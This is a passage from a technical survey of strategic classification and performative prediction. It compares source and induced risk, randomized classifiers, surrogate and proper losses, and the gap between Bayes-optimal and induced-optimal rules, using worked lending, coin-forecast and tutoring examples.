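The label after a move is therefore a counterfactual, the label this person would have had with different features. Miller and colleagues define a classifier's improvement as the average label after people respond minus the average label before. They say that the classifier incentivizes improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise. Under the improvement rule, a threshold of 0.5 raises the share of qualified people from 50 to 70 percent, while 0.7 leaves it at 50 percent because everyone who moves was already qualified. The 0.7 threshold therefore incentivizes gaming by their definition, even though nobody has deceived the lender.

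Checking whether the classifier uses causal features isn't enough, because the easiest way to change a non-causal feature may involve changing a causal one. For example, a test score doesn't cause skill, but a school that selects on the score can still raise skill if studying is the easiest way to score well.

The induced risk also depends on who moves. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* assumes that in spam filtering only spammers alter their messages. If only unqualified people move in the threshold example, and they are gaming, every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 has an induced risk of 0.2. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 keeps out unqualified people who make up 0.1 of the population, but it also rejects an equal share of qualified people, who no longer move. The induced risk at 0.7 was zero only because qualified people moved.

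### New domains, adversaries and sequences

Risk on a fixed new domain is measured on the same data for every classifier, so comparing classifiers by this risk means comparing numbers within one row of the table of decoupled risks. Finding the induced-optimal classifier requires comparing numbers from different rows.

Adversarial risk comes from research on attacks, such as small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. It measures the expected loss when an adversary makes the worst possible change to each input within some limit. With c(x) for the true label of x and 0-1 loss, a common version is

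E[max over allowed x′ of 1{h(x′) ≠ c(x)}],

where the term in braces counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. This version keeps the original label, like the strategic error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls it the "corrupted instance" definition and distinguishes it from an "error region" definition, which compares h(x′) with c(x′) and so uses the label of the new point. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that the second version is usually impossible to measure, because nobody has labeled the altered inputs. The same difficulty arises with improvement, because a lender has no labels for changes that people have yet to make.

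Applicants move to get accepted, not to cause mistakes as an adversary would. Suppose an adversary can move anyone by up to 0.2 in either direction. With the threshold at 0.7, it pushes qualified people between 0.7 and 0.9 below the line and leaves those between 0.5 and 0.7, who are already below it, where they are. The adversarial risk is therefore 0.4, while the induced risk under gaming is 0 because no qualified person wants to be rejected. Adversarial risk is an upper bound on induced risk as long as labels stay fixed and people move no further than the adversary could move them, but it can be much higher than the induced risk. It is also 0.4 for every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, so minimizing it wouldn't lead the lender to prefer 0.7 over 0.5.

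Adversarial risk is the induced risk under a map in which people respond to a classifier by making it as wrong as possible. Kehrenberg and colleagues accordingly treat adversarial attacks as a case of performative prediction. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) shows that the two problems can also coincide in less extreme cases. When the shift is linear in the model's parameters and tends to make classification harder, minimizing performative risk is equivalent to a robust classification problem in which an adversary may move points of one class toward the other. The spam example has the same structure, since only one class moves and all of its movement hurts the classifier.

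Average error over a sequence of deployments is also a different quantity, because it includes the errors of earlier models. Suppose a lender facing gaming uses a threshold of 0.5 for three months and 0.7 for the next nine, and people respond immediately. Its average error for the year is 0.05, although its final rule has an induced risk of 0. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) compares such a sequence with the best single model, which here is the threshold 0.7. The lender's regret averages 0.05 per month, all of it from the first three months. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* uses a similar measure, Stackelberg regret, but lets an adversary choose who arrives in each round. There may then be no fixed population from which to define D(h), but the regret is still well defined.

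If people respond late, the error in a given month may not be an induced risk. Suppose the lender lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 and applicants take a month to notice. In the first month, the lender's error is the decoupled risk of 0.5 on data from 0.7, which is 0. The next month, when applicants respond, the error rises to 0.2.

### Randomized classifiers

On a fixed distribution, a classifier that decides partly at random can't have a lower risk than the best deterministic one, since its risk is an average of the risks of the deterministic classifiers it chooses among. This argument fails for induced risk because people may respond differently to the random classifier than to any of the deterministic ones.

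*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that a randomized classifier can have lower induced risk than any deterministic one, even with only two feature values. Half the people are at 1 and unqualified, and half are at 2 and qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5 without changing the label. If the classifier accepts only people at 2, everyone at 1 moves there, and half of its decisions are wrong. Accepting everyone or rejecting everyone has the same error rate. A randomized classifier can instead always accept people at 2 and accept people at 1 with probability 0.5. Moving would then raise an unqualified person's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which is no more than it costs, so nobody moves. The classifier is wrong about half the people at 1, and its induced risk is 0.25.

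The lottery helps here because no feature value above 2 is available as a stricter threshold. It is unnecessary in the uniform example, where a threshold of 0.7 already reduces the induced risk to zero.

The lender also has to commit to the randomized classifier. Once no one changes their feature, it could accept only people at 2 and make no mistakes. The randomized classifier therefore isn't stable, since another classifier has a lower risk on the distribution that the randomized one induces. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a single feature and under mild conditions on costs, no randomized classifier that beats the best deterministic one is stable. They suggest adding noise to the features instead, because it is easier to commit to restricting one's information than to ignoring information one has.

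Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the analysis to arbitrary features and classes of classifiers. They assume that people know the probabilities but not which classifier will judge them. The best randomized classifier can't be worse than the best deterministic one, because always using the same classifier is a special case of randomizing. It can be better for three reasons, which are easiest to see with an even mixture of two classifiers:

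- Some people can afford to satisfy either classifier but not both, so gaming gets them accepted only half the time.
- Others give up, because half a chance of acceptance isn't worth the cost.
- People whom one of the classifiers already accepts may have too little to gain from satisfying the other.

All three effects can also hurt qualified people, so mixing helps only if those it deters are mostly unqualified.

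Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two decision trees on data about houses, consumer credit and card fraud, with simulated gaming. The mixtures were more accurate than the best single tree by up to 0.15, 0.08 and 0.13 respectively, depending on how hard gaming was. The advantage disappeared when gaming was very easy or very hard. Keeping a single tree secret sometimes worked as well or better at first, but on the card fraud data it fell behind the mixture once people had pooled about 100 observations of its decisions. Pooling does much less damage to a mixture, because knowing the probabilities doesn't reveal which tree will be drawn next.

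If the lender picks a classifier at random and people see it before they respond, the expected error is an average of ordinary induced risks, so randomizing no longer has an advantage over the best deterministic classifier. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) nevertheless finds that drawing the classifier before people respond is better in a repeated game. In that game, an adversary chooses each person who arrives, knowing only the probabilities, and the aim is to limit mistakes over many rounds rather than the induced risk on one population.

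Randomization has limits in the repeated game too. Hutton (2026) proves in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that if some classifier in the class would make no mistakes and the game is long enough, a known lower bound on the mistakes of deterministic learners also applies to randomized ones. The bound grows with the complexity of the class and with the largest number of alternative feature values that any person can reach.

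A lender may also be unable to use a lottery. Two applicants with identical records can get different decisions, which Braverman and Garg note may be illegal. Applicants also have to trust that the lender draws at random, which Geary and Gouk suggest may require audits or publicly verifiable randomness.

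## Induced risk for a general loss

The 0-1 loss counts every mistake equally, which doesn't suit a lender that loses four times as much by approving a defaulter as by rejecting a good customer. In the gaming example, the share of wrong decisions rose from 0.25 to 0.29. The lender approves 230 defaulters instead of 160 and rejects 60 good customers instead of 90, so its expected loss per applicant under these costs rises more sharply, from 0.73 to 0.98.

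Chen and colleagues cover such cases with the induced ℓ-risk:

Err_{ℓ,D(h)}(h) = E[ℓ(h; z)], with z drawn from D(h).

Here z is one person's features and label, (x, y), and ℓ(h; z) is the loss of h on that person. Under 0-1 loss, ℓ(h; z) is 1 when h(x) differs from y and 0 otherwise. The average of this loss is the probability that it is 1, so the formula reduces to P_{D(h)}(h(X) ≠ Y), the induced risk of the previous section.

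The June 2022 preprint by Chen and colleagues mistakenly puts an "arg min" over all classifiers in front of the expectation, which would make the risk a classifier instead of a number. The 2023 version removes the "arg min".

Perdomo and colleagues define performative risk by the same formula, with a parameter vector θ in place of h:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues want to find a good model to deploy, and they study retraining on the data that each deployment produces. Chen and colleagues instead ask how a given model will do without retraining, since retraining would only set off another response. The preprint's claim that performative prediction requires more knowledge of D(h) is true of many methods for minimizing performative risk, but the definition doesn't require that knowledge. Perdomo and colleagues also expect that the decision maker won't know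 the distribution map.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definition with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the outcome Y is either 1 or 0. The model's score, 1/2 + θX, is its forecast of the probability that Y = 1. After deployment, the true probability is

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX.

The number μ measures how informative X is about the outcome before there is a model, and ε measures how strongly the forecast moves the outcome toward the predicted value. For example, Y = 1 could mean that a borrower defaults on a loan from a bank that charges higher interest when it forecasts a higher risk of default.

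When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, borrowers with X = 1 default 70 percent of the time without a model. A model with θ = 0.4 predicts a 90 percent default rate for them, which raises their actual rate to 80 percent.

The loss is the squared error, (Y − score)². For an outcome that is 0 or 1, the expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Write m for μ + εθ, so that the true probability is 1/2 + mX. The variance is then 1/4 − m² and the squared gap is (m − θ)², whichever value X takes. Adding them gives

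PR(θ) = 1/4 − m² + (m − θ)²
= 1/4 − 2mθ + θ²
= 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

With the chosen numbers this is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ², which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4, where it equals 0.17. On the source distribution the forecast has no effect, so the risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + θ², and the best choice is θ = μ = 0.2. Deploying that source-optimal model gives an induced risk of 0.19. (The stable model, at θ ≈ 0.27, lies between the two.)

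| θ | Forecast for X = 1 | True probability for X = 1 | Source risk, squared loss | Induced risk, squared loss | Induced risk, 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.825 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

In the last column, the bank predicts default when the score is above 1/2 and repayment when it is below. Every positive θ then gives the same predictions, default for X = 1 and repayment for X = −1. These predictions are wrong with probability 1/2 − m = 0.3 − 0.25θ. This error is smallest at θ = 1, the largest value that Perdomo and colleagues allow, but the scores then fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the scores have to be probabilities, the best choice is θ = 0.5.

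All of these models make the same decisions, yet their induced 0-1 risks range from nearly 0.3 down to 0.05. The risks differ because the interest rate, and therefore the default rate, depends on the score, so the h in D(h) must denote the scoring function here. The error rate on source data doesn't distinguish these models, since it is 30 percent for all of them.

### The loss decides which model wins

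On the source data, the choice of loss hardly matters for the coin. The model with θ = 0.2 minimizes both the squared loss and the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It also ties with every other positive θ for the lowest 0-1 loss, the fraction of mistakes. After deployment, the best θ is about 0.34 for log loss, 0.4 for squared loss and 1 for 0-1 loss.

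Squared loss and log loss are both strictly proper: on a fixed distribution, only the true probability minimizes the expected loss. This property is the usual reason for training forecasters on them. But in the coin example, the forecast with the lowest induced risk under squared loss is 90 percent, for an event that then happens 80 percent of the time. Under log loss it is 84 percent, for an event that then happens about 78.5 percent of the time.

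The exaggeration in the coin example arises because a more extreme forecast widens the gap between forecast and truth but also lowers the variance, by pushing the outcome closer to certainty. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study this trade-off in a similar model, where a parameter α measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. With positive feedback, the best forecast under squared loss is too extreme, and it jumps to complete certainty once α reaches 1/2. With negative feedback, as when drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy, the best forecast is too cautious.

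Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that for every strictly proper loss there is a case in which exactly one forecast would be accurate but a different one has a lower expected loss. Under mild conditions on how outcomes respond, the best forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0. They also bound the inaccuracy, which must be small if outcomes respond weakly to the forecast. For events with two possible outcomes and a bounded response, one can design a loss whose best forecast is as close to accurate as desired, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In their simulations with a version of the squared loss, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common.

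One remedy in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* is to score a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the induced distribution. For the coin, if two borrowers have the same X and independent outcomes Y and Y′, the expected value of (score − Y)(score − Y′) is the squared gap between the score and the induced probability, without the variance of the outcome, so exaggerating the score no longer helps.

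An accurate forecast, however, can still be very poor. If an event always happens with exactly the probability predicted, a forecast of 50 percent is perfectly accurate but has a squared loss of 0.25, the worst available, while a forecast of 100 percent is equally accurate and has a loss of zero. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves more generally that a forecaster can pass every calibration test and still have the highest possible performative risk.

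### Training on a surrogate loss

Most training replaces the 0-1 loss with a surrogate such as the logistic loss. For a label y of ±1 and a real-valued score f(x) whose sign is the prediction, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). This loss divided by log 2 is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong. The scaled loss is therefore an upper bound on the 0-1 loss for every individual, and also on average over any distribution, including D(h). A model with a low induced logistic risk must also have a low induced 0-1 risk.

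The model with the lowest surrogate risk is not similarly guaranteed to make the fewest mistakes. On a fixed distribution, a surrogate is called consistent if driving its risk to the minimum over all scoring functions also drives the error rate to its minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives the standard condition that a convex surrogate is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as the logistic loss does.

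Consistency can fail once the data respond to the classifier. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a proof by Meunier and colleagues that no convex surrogate is consistent against an adversary who moves the inputs. Suppose that half the people at every feature value have label +1. A score of zero everywhere then minimizes the risk under a convex surrogate, and scores that are slightly positive in some places and slightly negative in others can come arbitrarily close to that minimum. On fixed data, a classifier with such scores is wrong about half the people, as any classifier would be. But an adversary who can move people between these places can get everyone misclassified, whereas a classifier that accepts everyone would still be right about half of them.

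This is a worst case. The known counterexample used one unusual population. Ordinary applicants would all move to the places with positive scores, leaving the error at one half. The coin is a milder example. If the bank restricts itself to scores between 0 and 1 and minimizes the induced squared loss exactly, it chooses θ = 0.4 and makes mistakes 20 percent of the time, while θ = 0.5 would reduce that to 17.5 percent.

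Training on source data with an ordinary surrogate also leaves out the effect of the prediction on the label. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) gives the example of a medical prognosis. If a patient's disease would progress with probability p, a pessimistic prognosis raises this to p + a(1 − p), perhaps through stress, while an optimistic one leaves it at p. Suppose a = 0.5 and a patient has p = 0.4. A model trained in the usual way predicts remission and is wrong 40 percent of the time. Predicting progression raises the chance of progression to 70 percent, so it is wrong only 30 percent of the time. The classifier with the least induced risk therefore predicts progression for this patient and for everyone else whose p is above one third.

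An ordinary surrogate can't represent this effect, because it depends only on the product y f(x), which shows whether the prediction agrees with the label. Kirev and colleagues show that when the label probabilities respond linearly, each person's contribution to the induced 0-1 risk is

α₁h(x) + α₂y + α₃y h(x) + α₄,

where the constants depend on the strength of the response and y is the label in the source data. Ordinary error has only the last two terms. The new term in h(x) alone means that making a certain prediction can be good or bad whatever the original label was. Kirev and colleagues replace h(x) and y h(x) with separate logistic terms. The result is a convex upper bound on the induced risk as long as neither α₁ nor α₃ is positive.

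The prognosis example meets this condition for every value of a, but a traffic app may not. Suppose predicting heavy traffic on a road lowers the probability of heavy traffic from p to p/2, and predicting a clear road raises it to 0.7p + 0.3. Then α₁ is 0.05, and the guarantee no longer holds.

In simulations on synthetic, credit and income data, Kirev and colleagues' method was more accurate than ordinary training, and its advantage grew with the strength of the response. With the strongest responses, its accuracy approached 100 percent because it learned to predict labels that its own predictions made certain.

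### Convex losses and non-convex risks

Practitioners like convex losses because any point where a convex function has zero slope is a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will not get stuck at a bad solution. On a fixed distribution, the risk is an average of convex losses, so it is also convex.

Induced risk need not. Take the coin with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.6, and let θ range from 0 to 0.5 so that every probability stays between 0 and 1. For any given x and y, the loss (y − 1/2 − θx)² is convex in θ, with a second derivative of 2. The induced risk is

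PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.2θ − 0.2θ²,

whose second derivative is −0.4. The curve bends downward throughout, falling from 0.25 at θ = 0 to 0.10 at θ = 0.5. In terms of the table of decoupled risks, each row is convex because the data in it are fixed, but the diagonal takes every entry from a different row.

Moving downhill still works in this example, because the risk falls all the way to θ = 0.5. It can fail if μ is 0.05 and θ can range from −0.5 to 0.5. The induced risk is then 0.25 − 0.1θ − 0.2θ², which peaks at θ = −0.25. An algorithm that starts to the left of the peak ends at θ = −0.5, where the risk is 0.25, instead of at θ = 0.5, where it is 0.15.

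Perdomo and colleagues prove that the induced risk can be concave even when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution map is insensitive enough for retraining to converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) adds that the induced risk may lack any structure that would make its stationary points, where the slope is zero, good solutions.

A common way to guarantee convexity is to assume that the response is weak compared with the curvature of the loss. The coin example suggests that this assumption is stricter than necessary. There, the coefficient of θ² is 1 − 2ε, so the risk is convex unless ε exceeds 0.5. If ε is negative, meaning that forecasting an outcome makes it less likely, the risk is convex however strong the effect.

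*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* gives a similar result for linear classifiers. It assumes that only the unfavored class moves, and that its features shift linearly with the classifier's weights in a direction that never lowers its scores. The performative risk is then convex for the squared, hinge and logistic losses, no matter how far people move. For the hinge and logistic losses, this is because the shift adds a convex function of the weights to the score of everyone in the unfavored class, and the loss on those people is a convex, increasing function of their score, which makes it convex in the weights too. If the shift makes classification easier instead, the guarantee no longer holds, and in an example with two Gaussian classes the risk became non-convex.

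### When only the outcome responds

Each loss can have a different induced-optimal model, so choosing a new loss normally means solving the whole problem again. Outcome performativity, in which a prediction affects only the label of the person it is about, can make this unnecessary. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes this setting with a function p*(x, ŷ), the probability of a good outcome for a person with features x who receives the prediction or decision ŷ. The best decision for each person is therefore the ŷ that minimizes expected loss under p*(x, ŷ), and it doesn't depend on what anyone else receives.

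Suppose a school district labels each student "on track" or "at risk" and gives every at-risk student a tutor. Student A would graduate with probability 0.5 without a tutor and 0.8 with one. For student B, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.95. These four probabilities are enough to find the best decision under any loss. The expected losses are in brackets, with the lower one first.

| What the loss counts | Student A | Student B |
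|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | On track (0.5 against 0.8) | On track (0.1 against 0.95) |
| Failures to graduate | At risk (0.2 against 0.5) | At risk (0.05 against 0.1) |
| Failures to graduate, plus 0.1 per tutor | At risk (0.3 against 0.5) | On track (0.1 against 0.15) |

Kim and Perdomo call the aim behind the first loss "forecasting" and the aim behind the second "steering". A district that minimizes forecasting errors leaves student A without a tutor, because tutoring would probably make the "at risk" label wrong.

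In practice p* may be too complicated to learn, and a rough approximation can be useless. In Kim and Perdomo's example, x and ŷ are each 1 or −1, and the probability of a good outcome is 1/2 + βxŷ. An intervention helps half the population and harms the other half by the same amount. Neither x nor ŷ is correlated with the outcome on its own, so a logistic regression with a separate term for each predicts 1/2 for everybody.

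Their solution is to learn a simpler function, p̃, that is only as accurate as the decisions require. They fix a family of losses and a class of decision rules to compete with. A performative omnipredictor is a p̃ from which one can read off, for every loss in the family, a rule whose induced risk is at most slightly above that of the best rule in the class. They show that it's enough for p̃ to pass two kinds of test:

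- For every loss and every competing rule, the expected loss calculated with outcomes from p̃ must be close to the expected loss with real outcomes.
- The same must hold for the rules that p̃ itself recommends.

The proof compares the recommended rule with any competitor. The recommended rule's real loss is close to its loss under p̃. Its loss under p̃ is no higher than the competitor's, because the recommendation is the best decision if p̃ is right. The competitor's loss under p̃ is also close to its real loss. The recommended rule's real loss can therefore exceed the competitor's by at most the sum of the two approximation errors.

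To find such a p̃, the learning algorithm starts with a rough guess and looks for a loss and a rule for which p̃ fails a test. It corrects p̃ where the test fails, then repeats the search. If each test has a tolerance of ε (unrelated to the coin's ε), the number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/ε². The size of p̃ depends on the complexity of the losses and rules, but not on that of p*.

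The algorithm needs data in which decisions were assigned at random, so the district would have to tutor some randomly chosen students and withhold tutoring from others. With this data, the district doesn't have to deploy each candidate rule to see how students respond, or assume that they respond weakly or smoothly. The search for failed tests becomes an ordinary supervised learning problem on the randomized data.

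The coin fits this setting too, because its feature never changes and each person's outcome depends only on their own X and score. Kim and Perdomo's results require a finite set of decisions, so the bank would have to round its scores, say to the nearest tenth. Using a single outcome model, it would then choose a score of 0.9 for X = 1 under squared loss and 1 under 0-1 loss. The method doesn't extend to applicants who pay down debt or open accounts to satisfy a rule, since their features change.

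## Why the two best classifiers can differ

In both the threshold example and the coin example, the source-optimal classifier did not have the least induced risk. The definitions show how this can happen:

h_S* = the h in H with the smallest Err_{D_S}(h)

h_T* = the h in H with the smallest Err_{D(h)}(h)

A lender can find h_S* by comparing all the candidates on the same people, but to find h_T* it has to test each candidate on the people who have responded to it. If the responses differ, a candidate that makes more mistakes than another on the source data may make fewer when each is tested on the data its own deployment produces.

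The same conclusion follows because the distribution map appears only in the second line. Suppose two towns have identical applicants before deployment, but people in the first ignore the lender's rule and people in the second game it as in the threshold example. The source-optimal threshold is 0.5 in both towns, but the induced-optimal threshold is 0.5 in the first and 0.7 in the second. The lender therefore can't find the induced-optimal threshold for both towns from source data alone.

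Whether the two classifiers differ, and by how much, depends on where people move and how easy their labels are to predict once they get there.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the induced risk into two parts. Let φ be the model in use now and θ a possible replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The formula holds for any model because it adds and subtracts the same number. The first term is the error of θ on present data, and they call reducing it "learning". The term in square brackets is the change in that error when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ), and they call reducing it "steering". Ordinary training only does learning. One can replace D(φ) with D_S to compare a classifier with its performance before any deployment.

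Suppose a lender sorts applicants by savings into three levels, L, M and H. Applicants move up one level if that gets them accepted, and otherwise stay where they are. Someone who moves up becomes as likely to repay as the people already at that level.

| Level | Would repay | Share before deployment | Share if the lender accepts M and H | Share if it accepts only H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
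| M | 60% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| H | 95% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The Bayes rule accepts M and H, because most people at those levels repay. On the source data, it wrongly rejects a tenth of the people at L and wrongly accepts 40 percent of those at M and 5 percent of those at H. Its source risk is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.21. Accepting only H wrongly rejects the 60 percent of people at M who would repay, so its source risk is 0.29.

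When the lender deploys the Bayes rule, everyone at L moves up to M. The group at M doubles in size, and the lender is wrong about 40 percent of it, so the risk rises to 0.32 from M plus 0.01 from H, or 0.33. If the lender accepts only people at H, those at M move up to H, where 95 percent repay. The people at L stay, since one step would take them only to M. The induced risk is then 0.04 from L plus 0.03 from H, or 0.07.

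| Rule | Source risk | Change from moving the data | Induced risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Accept M and H | 0.21 | +0.12 | 0.33 |
| Accept only H | 0.29 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| Reject everyone | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

The four rules left out of the table, such as accepting L but not M, all have an induced risk above 0.33. Accepting only H is therefore induced-optimal. Its risk on the source data is 0.08 higher than the Bayes rule's, but the change in risk caused by people moving is 0.34 lower, so its induced risk is 0.26 lower.

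A lender can steer people unintentionally. The lender that accepts M and H, for example, moves people to the level where it is most often wrong.

When P(Y|X) stays fixed, the middle column equals a covariance over the source population, a form that Chen and colleagues use in a proof. The covariance is between the weight at a person's features (the new density divided by the old) and whether the classifier is wrong about that person. A positive covariance means that people have moved to where the classifier makes more mistakes. If the lender accepts only H, the weights at L, M and H are 1, 0 and 3, and its error rates there are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.05. The covariance is then negative, because M, which has the highest error rate, empties while H, which has the lowest, triples in size.

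### Knowing the true probabilities

One might object that the gap comes from not knowing P(Y|X). If P(Y|X) is fixed, a lender that has learned it exactly knows the best decision at every level of X, and that decision stays the same when people move between levels. On this view, the Bayes rule should remain the best rule after deployment.

The objection is right that the Bayes rule is at least as good as any other on every distribution that can arise. The decoupled risks in the savings example confirm this:

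| Source of the data | Risk of accepting M and H | Risk of accepting only H |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| After accepting M and H | **0.33** | 0.49 |
| After accepting only H | 0.07 | **0.07** |

The Bayes rule has the lowest risk, or ties for the lowest, in every row. But the lender can't choose the rule and the row separately. If it deploys the Bayes rule, it gets the data in the middle row and a risk of 0.33. To get the data in the bottom row, it has to accept only H. The data it collects under the Bayes rule also make accepting only H look worse than before, with a risk of 0.49 instead of 0.29.

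Knowing the true probabilities tells the lender how to decide about a given person, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about that person. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, show this with the log loss. They split a model's expected log loss after people respond into three parts:

- the loss from relevant information that the model doesn't have, which would remain even if the lender refitted it to the new data;
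- the loss from having fitted the model to the old data instead of the new;
- the entropy of the outcomes, which is the uncertainty left when the true probabilities are known.

In the savings example, a lender that forecasts 10, 60 and 95 percent for the three levels has none of the first two kinds of loss, before or after deployment. Its log loss is all entropy, which is highest at M because 60 percent is closest to an even chance. The forecasts stay the same and equally accurate, but the average loss changes from 0.44 before deployment to 0.58 if the lender accepts M and H, or to 0.25 if it accepts only H.

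Góis and colleagues also prove that a strict rule can sometimes eliminate all mistakes. They assume that a factor the lender can't observe affects the outcome only within a limited range of the observed features, and that everyone in this range can move out of it in the favorable direction. The lender can then accept only people beyond the range, which leads those inside it to improve until their outcomes are certain.

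For example, suppose incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. People repay if their income plus any family help is at least $50,000, and a random 60 percent have $10,000 of help available, which the lender can't see. Everyone with an income above $50,000 repays, nobody below $40,000 does, and in between 60 percent do. The Bayes rule accepts incomes from $40,000 and has a source risk of 0.04. If people can really raise their income by up to $10,000, those between $30,000 and $40,000 move up to the cutoff, and the rule's risk doubles to 0.08. A cutoff of $50,000 has a higher source risk, 0.06, but an induced risk of zero. Its induced risk is still zero if people can raise their income by up to $20,000, while the Bayes rule's rises to 0.12.

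Horowitz and Rosenfeld observed the same effect in simulations. In one, they added noise to the labels of two groups so that no classifier could separate them perfectly. Ordinary training reached 80 percent accuracy when people didn't respond to the classifier, but 54 percent when they did. A method that anticipated how people would move but assumed their labels would stay the same reached 80 percent. Their own method, which also anticipated changes in the labels, reached 89 percent by encouraging people to move to where a positive label was more likely. On card fraud data with simulated responses, the best version of their method was 88 percent accurate, compared with 67 percent for ordinary training. They labeled people who had moved using a model trained on the real data, and kept that model fixed. P(Y|X) could still change, because the classifiers also used features that people could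 alter without affecting the outcome. These experiments show how large the effect can be when some changes in features change the outcome, but not how often changes in features do so.

Source data also can't provide everything the objection requires, because people may move to feature values that nobody had before. In a spam experiment, Horowitz and Rosenfeld made one feature helpful up to the highest values in the original data and harmful beyond them. The method that assumed fixed labels rewarded this feature, which caused 7 percent of cases to change from a positive label to a negative one. Under that assumption the method was 91 percent accurate, but its true accuracy was 84 percent.

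### How large the gap can be

Two classifiers with almost the same source risk can have very different induced risks. In a modified version of the savings example, 98 percent of people are at L, where nobody repays, 1 percent are at M, where 51 percent repay, and 1 percent are at H, where everybody does. Accepting M and H has a source risk of 0.0049, and accepting only H has 0.0051. A lender would need a very large test set to detect this difference. After deployment, everyone at L moves to M under the first rule, which is then wrong 48.5 percent of the time, while the second rule is never wrong.

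This is nearly the worst that can happen to the Bayes rule when P(Y|X) is fixed. The rule is wrong at most half the time at any feature value, so its induced risk can't exceed 0.5, however people change their features. This limit no longer holds under gaming, when people change their features but keep their old labels. If the people who move from L to M do this, the lender accepts all of them and none repay, so the Bayes rule's error is above 98 percent. A rule that accepts only H still has an error of about 0.5 percent.

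The gap can be arbitrarily large when the loss has no upper limit. *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives an example in which a model is a single number θ, deploying it moves every data point to εθ, and the loss on a data point z is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². If β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75, and all the data are at zero before deployment, the source risk is θ²/2, which is smallest at θ = 0. The induced risk is −θ²/4, which is largest at θ = 0, so the source-optimal model is the worst one to deploy. If θ can be anything from −10 to 10, its induced risk is 25 above the minimum, and a wider range makes the gap larger.

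### Gamed labels and restricted classes

In the savings example, the gap comes from uneven label noise: outcomes are harder to predict at some levels than at others. Gaming can cause a gap even without label noise. In the threshold example with gaming, the features determined the labels perfectly before deployment, but the source-optimal threshold still had an induced risk of 0.2.

Gaming changes P(Y|X) because people keep their labels when they change their features. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that the probability of a positive label at any point after the response is an average of the original probabilities at the points people came from, weighted by how many came from each. Suppose the applicants in the original savings example only appear to have more savings. If the lender accepts only H, then H contains the 40 percent of applicants who came from M, of whom 60 percent repay, and the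 20 percent who were already there, of whom 95 percent repay. The repayment rate at H is therefore (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95) / 0.6, or about 72 percent.

The induced risk of accepting only H is then 0.21 instead of 0.07. This equals the source risk of the Bayes rule, because after the response the lender accepts the same people the Bayes rule would have accepted had nobody moved. The lender can't do better under gaming. A person's original features determine where they move and therefore what the lender decides, so the rule and the response together act as a single rule applied to the original features, and no such rule has an error below 0.21. When people really improve, their labels change too, and this limit no longer applies.

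A lender can reduce gaming by leaving out features that don't affect repayment, but it then loses some information. Góis and colleagues simulated a lender with one feature that causes repayment and another that only correlates with it. The further people were willing to move, the less the induced-optimal classifier relied on the correlated feature, until it ignored it. Classifiers that used the correlated feature lost accuracy when people moved further than the lender had planned for.

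A third cause is a hypothesis class that doesn't contain the Bayes rule. In an artificial example, 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of people are at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Everyone at levels 2 and 4 is qualified, and nobody else is. People can really move up by as many as two levels, and they stop at the first one that gets them accepted. The lender may use only threshold rules, which accept everyone at or above a chosen level.

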